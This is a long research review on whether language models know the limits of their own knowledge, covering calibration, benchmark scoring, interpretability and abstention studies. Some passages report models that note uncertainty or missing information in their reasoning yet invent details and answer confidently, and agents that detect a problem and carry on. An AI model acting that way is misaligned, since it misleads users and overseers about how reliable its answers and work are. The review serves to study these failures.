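A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer will be right. It can pick up information that is missing from the model's output, but training it requires labeled examples and access to the model's internals. A probe can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, as can any second model used to check the first.

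Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with P(True), the probability a model gives the token "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. For Llama 3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, calibration error was 0.170 for stated confidence and 0.161 for P(True). Part of the error arises because models tend to affirm whatever answer they are given. When the researchers also asked about several alternative answers and measured how far the model's own answer stood out, the error fell to 0.065. They had chosen four small models in which this adjusted signal was better calibrated than stated confidence, so other models may not show the same gap.

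### The 2022 results

Much of this research starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied models with up to 52 billion weights, and most of the models had been trained only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's token probabilities were well calibrated.

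This result shows only that the model could weigh the listed options against one another. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse, and the model chose the new option too rarely. They therefore asked about one answer at a time, using P(True). With 20 worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers overall. Without examples, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped with short answers, but less with long ones such as computer programs.

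P(True) requires an answer to judge, but Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output of the model to predict the share that were correct. The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the largest model could usually answer from those it could not.

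| Test questions | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing short Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Some of what the model learned from trivia carried over to every other task, but its calibration did not transfer well. The model was mostly underconfident on new tasks, but after training on four tasks it became overconfident on the word problems, which were not among the four. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint, although the model had been trained on questions alone.

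A model could score well on this test by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other model's.

### How training on human ratings changed calibration

Developers usually train a chatbot further after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, and training makes the kinds of reply they prefer more probable. Kadavath and colleagues found that the token probabilities of models trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. RLHF had made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort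 the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

OpenAI found a similar change in GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards. Hedna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that the stated confidence of models trained with RLHF is typically better calibrated than their token probabilities. The most reliable measure of a model's confidence therefore depends on how the developer trained it.

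### Why scoring rewards guessing

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements made by a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to both the initial training on text and the training that follows.

The first part connects writing true statements with recognizing them. Any language model can serve as a judge of statements, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

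rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate of this judge − correction terms.

The judge's error rate is measured on a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen errors. The corrections are small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities are calibrated in a limited sense. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are impossible to judge unless they appear in the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

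A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it fails at predicting text. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable for every system, and later training could in principle teach a model to decline. Models also hallucinate because developers compare them on benchmarks that reward guessing. On such a benchmark, a model that knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly will score higher on average if it guesses than if it declines.

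| Points for a wrong answer | Average score if it declines 40 questions | Average score if it guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| −1 | 60 | 28 |
| −9 | 60 | −260 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but under its grading instructions that response might still score lower than a fair answer that contains a false statement.

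They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9 points. By the threshold rule from the first section, answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above t. They want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring method, because a separate test for hallucinations would have little influence if the main rankings still rewarded guessing.

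The argument shows which behavior earns the highest score, but not how strongly benchmark scores shape the training of real models. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *CALIBER*. They trained two models on mathematics problems and required them to state their confidence, but rewarded only correct answers and a valid format, so inaccurate confidence was not penalized. The larger model's accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.53. The smaller model's AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.50, so its confidence no longer helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

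### A default refusal that familiarity switches off

In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced how groups of internal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect whether it answers a question. One group, which they associated with being unable to answer, was active by default and led the model to decline. If a question named a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppressed this group and the model answered. For the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the group stayed active and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

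This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The familiar name apparently suppressed the model's refusal to answer.

The two accounts are compatible. Scoring could explain why training leaves the refusal too easy to suppress, and the circuit could explain which questions then get a false answer. But the circuit evidence comes from one model, and the tracing method captures only part of the computation.

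### Training ten models to predict their own accuracy

If models have useful information about their limits but express it badly, training might help them express it better. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, tested what ten models learn from such training. They trained a probe, together with LoRA additions to each model, to estimate the model's confidence before it answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The test questions covered topics that the training questions did not.

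The correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for stated confidence before training and 0.73 for the probe's estimate after training, and it improved in every model and data set. Some of the increase may come from switching from stated confidence to a probe, since an untrained probe would give arbitrary numbers and could not be used as the baseline.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with two properties of the model's answers. Accuracy on a question is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favor:

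consistency = 1 − entropy of the answer probabilities ÷ highest possible entropy.

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88. The model's accuracy is 97% if the favored option is right and 1% if it is wrong, but a confidence signal based on consistency is the same in both cases.

The table shows the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, in one training run on each subject.

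| Training and test subject | Trained confidence and accuracy | Trained confidence and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The arithmetic test problems were between kinds the model had trained on in difficulty. The medical test covered separate specialties, such as ophthalmology. On the medical test, the model was far too confident on many questions for which it reliably chose the same wrong option, and its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing.

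Other combinations of training and test subjects gave the same pattern. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. The further a question was from the training questions, the more closely confidence matched consistency. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation. During training, models learned to track consistency before accuracy.

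Yax and colleagues interpret tracking consistency and tracking accuracy as two kinds of self-knowledge. Consistency is a property of the model's current state, so a signal based on it is available for any question. To track accuracy, the model has to learn how well it does on particular topics, much as an outside observer could, and what it learns is of little use on other topics. When the researchers attached the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy, so the consistency signal doesn't depend on reading the final answer probabilities.

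On topics outside its training, the trained confidence tends to miss self-consistent errors, as semantic entropy does. The ten models were small, with 3 to 9 billion weights by the researchers' description, and were compressed to save memory. They answered without written reasoning. Larger models that can check their work might catch some self-consistent errors, but this study could not test that.

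### A shared sense of difficulty

Consistency is at least specific to a particular model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) examined whether a model's stated confidence also contains anything specific to that model. They tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Each model judged, yes or no, whether it could answer a question, and the researchers compared these judgments with its results.

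On the factual benchmarks, the models differed mostly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. They ranked the questions in roughly the same order of difficulty. If one model says yes to the eight easiest questions out of ten and another to the five easiest, they disagree about three questions only because the first has a higher cutoff for difficulty.

The models' shared ranking also predicted results only weakly. On a set of general-knowledge questions, its correlation with actual difficulty was 0.59. This fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed or nearly all had the same result. Much of the apparent self-knowledge came from questions that were obviously easy or obviously too hard.

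The main test compared models in pairs. If model A predicts that it can answer a question and model B predicts that it cannot, A should do better on that question. Moran and Whiting measured this with a correlation that is 0 when confidence is useless for comparing the two models and 1 when it predicts the better model perfectly. The average correlation was 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for competition mathematics and 0.072 for a set of easier mathematics problems. A difference in overall ability can produce a positive value without any self-knowledge about individual questions, since a stronger model may predict success more often and also answer correctly more often. When they compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except the easier mathematics set.

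That exception came from reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, they often solved it first and then reported the result. The relation appeared mainly in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, and was not significant in pairs of the same type. Moran and Whiting do not count solving the problem first as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. An estimate based on a trial attempt may still help a user decide whether to trust an answer.

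In a further test, for each row of the table, they asked one model the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes replies to predict whether it would be right. The table compares this method with the average judgment of all the models, and with a simple classifier that used the question and counts of features in the model's written reasoning, such as "maybe" and "wait".

| Benchmark and model | Own judgment (AUROC) | Average of all models | Simple classifier |
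|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Easier mathematics, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| University-level subjects, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Scientific programming, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Competition mathematics, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| General knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

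The group average was as good as or better than the model's own judgment in every row. This alone does not rule out self-knowledge, because averaging many judgments reduces random error. The pairwise comparison is stronger evidence, but it used a single yes or no per question, so it could not distinguish a confident yes from a hesitant one. The classifier's results suggest that the reasoning text sometimes contained useful signs of doubt that the final judgment did not reflect.

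### Calibration training that transfers

Finlay and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that models can learn something general about their reliability. Their method, CALIBER, makes a model state its confidence before it starts reasoning and again after it has answered. During training, the model attempts each problem several times. The target for the first estimate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the target for the second is 1 if the particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each estimate p earns a reward of

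1 − (p − target)².

This formula gives the highest average score when the model's stated confidence equals the chance that its answer is right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while a stated confidence of 1 scores only 0.70. The model also receives a reward for correct answers, because otherwise it could score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

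Training used only mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table shows calibration error and AUROC for the second estimate, before and after training, on similar problems and three other question sets. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual ones. The two models have 7 and 30 billion weights.

| Questions | Error, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Error, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
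|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Calibration improved everywhere, including on subjects far from mathematics. But on GPQA the smaller model became no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It had learned to be less confident about such questions in general. A shared sense of difficulty could explain this. The larger model improved on both measures. On SimpleQA both models were right only about 5% of the time and remained badly overconfident.

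Hedna and colleagues train a model without labeled answers. Their method moves the model's stated confidence towards its adjusted P(True), and repeats the training when it detects a change in the incoming questions. For Llama 3.2-3B, calibration error fell from 0.170 to 0.050 over 2,000 questions of four types. But because the target comes from the model itself, the training would not correct high confidence in a wrong answer that also gets a high P(True).

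### Fine-tuning for self-knowledge

A model that is usually right can appear to know itself well by always claiming to know the answer. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, control for this with a measure from psychology. They ask a question and, in a separate conversation, ask whether the model knows the answer. The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model claims to know, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for wrongly answered ones. The score is

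d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z puts a percentage on the probit scale described earlier. Rates of 80% and 50% give a score of 0.84, and equal rates give zero.

Gemini 3 Flash's claims about whether it knew the answer matched its results on 90.7% of trivia questions. It answered 92.7% of them correctly, so it would have had a higher match rate if it had always claimed to know. Its d′, a measure of how well its claims distinguished the questions it got right from those it got wrong, was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three scores are above zero, so each model had some ability to tell which answers it knew.

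Park and colleagues trained small models by making many slightly altered copies, testing each on both kinds of question, and shifting the weights towards the copies that did best. This raised the d′ of a model with 3 billion weights from 0.29 to 1.02. When they instead allowed it to reply "I don't know" to the original question, a format it had not trained on, it declined or answered appropriately in 78% of cases, up from 60%.

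They also tested newly learned facts by first teaching a model with 1.5 billion weights the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then giving it the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. Its d′ for the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practiced judging its knowledge of them. Earlier familiarity with the events cannot explain this. But the model answered only 51% of the questions correctly, which suggests that it mostly knew the ones it had trained on. Recognizing those questions would then be enough to score well, much as recognizing a familiar name stops Claude from refusing to answer.

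### Acting on confidence and introspection

Some experiments avoid self-reports. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, describes a game in which a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong. Eight of 11 models raised their score this way on multiple-choice GPQA questions, but only two did so on SimpleQA. Some of the others passed too many questions or too few, which can hide an ability to detect uncertainty.

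To separate self-knowledge from such habits, the report also gives the correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether it had been right in an earlier test. Most of the correlations were above zero, and the highest was 0.32. Even that figure may overstate the model's self-knowledge, because a model can use clues such as the length of the question.

A second game tested whether models can anticipate their own answers. The prompt said that the model's earlier answer was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing the earlier answer. Several models changed their answers more often than when the prompt said only that the earlier answer had been lost. However, two of the four models whose probabilities were available also became less certain, so they may just have chosen more randomly.

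*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on introspection, a model's ability to access internal states that outside observers cannot access. In some experiments, researchers insert a pattern representing a concept into a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices. Models sometimes identify the concept, but this ability is fragile. Other experiments suggest that models can monitor and control only a small part of their internal activity. Moran and Whiting cite a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues in which fine-tuned models predicted their own behavior better than outside observers did.

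These results are evidence that models have some access to their own states. But a model could detect an inserted concept, or predict its exact reply, without any information about whether the reply is true.

### What would reconcile the findings

Many of the results fit together if confidence draws on several kinds of information:

| Source of confidence | Specific to one model? | Can it reveal a stable error? |
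|---|---|---|
| How hard questions of this kind usually are | No | Only by lowering confidence in all answers to such questions |
| How concentrated the model's answers are | Yes, though similar models may overlap | No |
| How often the model has been right on this topic | Yes | Yes, close to topics where it has a record |

Training can improve the use of all three, so calibration training can succeed even if confidence fails to track accuracy on distant topics. A low calibration error also doesn't require knowledge specific to the model.

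Yax and colleagues found that a model's own consistency influences its trained confidence on distant topics, but Moran and Whiting found almost nothing specific to the individual model in untrained yes-or-no judgments. These findings conflict, perhaps because models have information about their own knowledge but do not express it without training. Alternatively, models that learned from similar text may be uncertain about the same questions, so one model's consistency also predicts another's accuracy.

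An experiment could test both explanations with two models of equal overall accuracy. Researchers would train a probe on each model, then use both probes to predict both models' results on distant topics. If consistency tells a model about its own knowledge, each probe should predict its own model better on questions that one model answers consistently and the other does not. If the probes show no such advantage, the trained confidence mostly reflects how hard the questions are for both models.

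The harder cases are questions that both models answer consistently but differently, so at least one is consistently wrong. A probe that succeeded on these questions would have found something beyond consistency. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) came closest to this design and found a small advantage for self-prediction, but they did not separate consistent errors from uncertain answers.

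## Whether more capable models know their limits better

Many of the models studied so far were small, and newer models have replaced most of the rest. If models get better at recognizing their limits as they become more capable, the failures of today's warning signals may be temporary.

### The argument from capability

To do well at many tasks, a system has to predict accurately, including how reliable it is. If that skill carries over to new situations and the system acts on the uncertainty it detects, a more capable system should also be better at judging when to stop.

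Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues rely on part of this argument when they defend local generalization by calling knowledge transfer between similar situations fundamental to intelligence. Kadavath and colleagues provided some early evidence for the argument when they found that their larger models gave better calibrated estimates of their own correctness.

Competence depends on prediction, but most tasks reward correct choices regardless of whether the model's probabilities are accurate. A model that picks the correct option out of four gets full marks whether it gave that option a probability of 40% or 99%. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded models only for correct answers, the models became worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

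Predicting its own reliability helps a system only if it has an alternative to answering. An agent with a calculator benefits from knowing how often its mental arithmetic is wrong. A model taking an exam that gives no credit for "I don't know" should guess even when it is likely to be wrong, so training on such exams doesn't reward it for recognizing those cases. A model may also predict its own errors fairly well by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Moran and Whiting found that the judgments of 20 models mostly reflected this shared difficulty.

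A system learns to judge its limits from its past successes and failures, so the skill may not carry over to new situations. Yax and colleagues found that on topics far from the training questions, a model's confidence mostly reflected how consistent its answers were. Results for image models are more encouraging. Larger classifiers were often better calibrated on heavily corrupted images, and broad pretraining improved the detection of novel inputs.

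Finally, a system can detect a problem and carry on, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did on HiL-Bench.

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that stronger models detect their limits better than weaker ones do. Stronger models may still exceed their limits just as often, because people give them harder work.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, built *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of short factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated agent writes them from authoritative sources, and the team tests them on models from several companies to make sure they are hard. The models cannot search for answers. The team prompts them to answer only if they are confident, because declining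 is better than being wrong.

One question asks for the energy content of a type of coke, a fuel made from coal, to one decimal place. A second language model grades the reply. "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as no answer. The benchmark then reports three measures:

accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (all questions − right answers)

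net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions.

The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer, instead of declining or giving a partly right one. It can be misleading on its own. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, although it is almost always right. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is more informative for a user:

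confident errors = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

"Confident" here means only that the model chose to answer despite the instruction. The benchmark does not ask for a probability.

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so by the threshold rule from the first section, a model maximizes it by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. A model that declined every question would have scored zero, placing it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025.

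### The most accurate and the most reticent models

In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed questions that had become too easy, so scores are not comparable with version 1. The table shows four models from the November 1, 2026 ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The company's summary gives the top three scores on each measure, and the rest are exact values or limits calculated from the formulas. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly.

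| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Confident errors, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | at most 66% | at most about 53% | at most 18% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 50% | 4% | 2% to 4% |

The most accurate model, Fable 5.1, was far from the most likely to decline to answer. Compared with Carbon, it answered about an additional 9% of the questions correctly, but also about an additional 17% wrongly. If a right answer gains one point, Carbon is the better choice whenever a wrong answer loses more than about half a point. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, which means a model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident, Carbon would average 0.17 points per question and Fable 5.1 would average −1.3.

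These results do not show that capability and reticence conflict. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Carbon also led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. The comparison is slightly circular, because the hallucination rate counts for 5% of the index, so the difference between 69% and 11% is worth 2.9 points. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) also attributes that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, neither of which is in the table, had overtaken Carbon on the index by November 18.

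A model can have a low hallucination rate without much knowledge or ability. In Artificial Analysis's September 2026 ranking for version 1, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion weights, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can achieve such a rate by declining nearly every question it would get wrong, or by declining nearly every question whether or not it could answer correctly.

### From one generation to the next

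Version 1 allows a comparison over about a year. The table lists models roughly in order of release. The figures for the first four models come from Jackson and colleagues. Those for the two larger Gemini models and GPT-5.5 follow from the accuracy and net scores in later Artificial Analysis rankings, and are approximate because those scores are rounded. The accuracy and hallucination rates for the last two models come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

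| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Confident errors, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | about 90% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | about 50% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | about 85% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22% |
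| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% |

The strongest models give fewer wrong answers than their predecessors did, but mainly because they answer more questions correctly. Their hallucination rates show no steady trend. The rate fell sharply between two Gemini models, rose slightly from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and was higher for Fable 5.1 than for Claude 4.1 Opus. Fable 5 got four times as many questions right as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, but gave wrong answers to the same share of questions.

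Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that accuracy was strongly related to size among models with downloadable weights. But Jackson and colleagues found that overall ability did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, had a better net score than several newer ones that beat it on general benchmarks.

### Why the remaining errors are harder to notice

A model's hallucination rate can rise even if it gets no worse at recognizing its ignorance. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It knows the answers to 40, recognizes that it doesn't know another 40, and has learned false answers to the remaining 20. Its successor learns the answers to 30 of the questions that the first model recognized it couldn't answer, and nothing else changes. Both models give 20 false answers, but if the hallucination rate is the share of false answers among questions not answered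 correctly, it rises from 20 out of 60 (33%) to 20 out of 30 (67%).

| | Right | Declined | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Newer model | 70 | 10 | 20 | 67% |

The hallucination rate doubles because the newer model has filled the knowledge gaps that were easy to notice. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. Comparing models on the questions each of them fails is therefore biased against the better model, because the questions it still fails are a harder set.

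This effect explains only part of the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. If every newly correct answer had replaced one that Fable 5 declined to give, and the number of wrong answers had stayed the same, the hallucination rate would have risen to 67.1%. The remaining 5.5 points come from additional wrong answers. Fable 5.1 answered an additional 1.8% of all questions correctly and an additional 1.8% incorrectly, so its net score was unchanged, as if it had answered extra questions and got half of them right.

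A small share of the answers came from other models, because Anthropic's service sends requests flagged by its safety filter to an Opus model. For Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across the whole index.

### Declining as a trained policy

A model that declines more often may have learned more about its limits, or training may only have made it more cautious. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the instruction to answer only if confident sets no threshold for confidence. One model may answer at a 50% chance of being right and another only at 90%, even if both estimate their chances equally well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5, which led the index at its release, had a hallucination rate of 50% because it tended to answer even when uncertain.

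The two Gemini 3 models show how quickly the policy can change. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro, but wrong answers fell from 40% of all questions to 22%. A gain in general knowledge would normally have raised accuracy too. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a drop of 38 percentage points in the hallucination rate.

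However, the newer model declined selectively. It gave about 19 fewer right or wrong answers per 100 questions. If it had dropped these at random from the older model's 56 right and 40 wrong answers, it would have lost about 11 right ones, but its accuracy fell by only one point. So the newer model had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, unless it had also learned many new facts that made up for the right answers it dropped. The scores don't show whether the older model had the same information and answered anyway, or whether the later training produced it.

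A better test of self-knowledge would require models to answer every question and give a probability that each answer is right, so that researchers could compute the AUROC or compare error rates at equal coverage. Artificial Analysis already asks for a confidence score with each answer on HLE-Diamond, another of its benchmarks, but it reports only accuracy there.

### Questions that have no answer

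A model can also fail to notice that a question is unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. For example, a user says a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, are unclear, or concern facts that have changed since the model was trained.

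For mathematics and science, the researchers took problems from standard benchmarks and deleted everything before the final question, including the information needed to solve them. They also kept the original versions, so that a model could not do well by declining every question. A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out what was missing or declined to answer. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

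Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made little difference. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights had nearly the same average score, and Qwen 2.5 32B did about as well as GPT-4o, which was one of the two best models overall.

Training models to write out their reasoning made them worse at abstaining. In two such models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstention was 24% lower on average than in versions without this training. It fell even in mathematics and science, which such training emphasizes. Allowing more reasoning before the answer raised accuracy on answerable problems but generally reduced abstention further.

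In their written reasoning, the models sometimes expressed uncertainty or identified missing information, but they then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer. In these cases, as with Claude on HiL-Bench, the reasoning contained a usable warning signal that the model did not act on.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers published copies from each stage of training. Over the whole of training, abstention improved for most kinds of question but not for those with missing context. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, reduced abstention. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that rewarding only right answers teaches models to guess. A carefully written instruction raised abstention, which suggests that part of the problem was the models' policy on when to answer, though Kirichenko and colleagues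 doubt that instructions can fix the rest.

The benchmark is an imperfect test of self-knowledge. A model can decline to take sides on a moral dilemma by following a convention for assistants, without estimating its own reliability. A small language model classified which replies counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The tested models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old, but the 2026 models tested on HiL-Bench had a similar weakness.

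One result is that more accurate models tended to abstain less on questions whose answers had changed since training, but more on mathematics problems with missing information. A model that is better at mathematics is more likely to detect that information is missing. When an answer changes, the question still reads the same, so the model can only detect that it asks about the kind of fact that tends to change. A model that learned the old answer better may even be more likely to give it.

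### Why obscure facts say little about new situations

The questions in AA-Omniscience are difficult, but their answers come from published sources, and in version 1 fewer than 2% of the questions concerned information that first became public in 2025. A model's training data may therefore contain the answer even if the model fails to produce it.

*Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Thinking for longer recovered up to 65% of the facts they could not recall directly. On such questions, "I don't know" often means that the model has failed to recall a fact it has stored. A model could become good at detecting failed recall and still be unable to detect when its knowledge does not apply.

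A question about an obscure fact also tends to contain a clue, such as an unfamiliar name. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an unfamiliar name left the default refusal active. But a new situation may consist entirely of familiar parts. An agent that manages a company's servers may recognize every command and machine but not know that someone has connected the test system to the real customer database. A signal that responds to unfamiliar names would not activate in this case.

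The test conditions are also unusually favorable. The prompt warns the model that it may not know the answer, declining carries no penalty, and each question requires only one decision. An agent at work usually gets no such warning and may have to notice a problem halfway through a long task, when stopping means leaving the task unfinished.

Training on similar questions could improve the score without improving performance elsewhere. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, with almost no average difference. This is good evidence that models have not simply memorized the public answers. But the private questions have the same format, so they don't test whether a habit of declining short factual questions extends to other kinds of task.

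Tasks that are new to the model would provide stronger evidence. GPT-6 Astra scored high enough on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles that it shouldn't refuse them all, but too low to expect to solve every one. Researchers could ask a model before each puzzle how likely it is to succeed, then compare its forecasts with its results and with forecasts from another model of similar ability.

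## Agents that misjudge their own abilities and surroundings

A user can check a chatbot's answer before relying on it. An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, for example by editing files and running programs, so its estimate of its own ability can determine whether it starts a task, asks for help or stops. It also has to judge its situation, because an action that is harmless in a test can do damage on a real system.

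### Forecasts before the work starts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed language models 1,140 short programming tasks and asked how likely they were to solve each one. The prompt warned that failing after a confident forecast would have very serious consequences. The models attempted the tasks in separate conversations. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task first and then report the result as a forecast.

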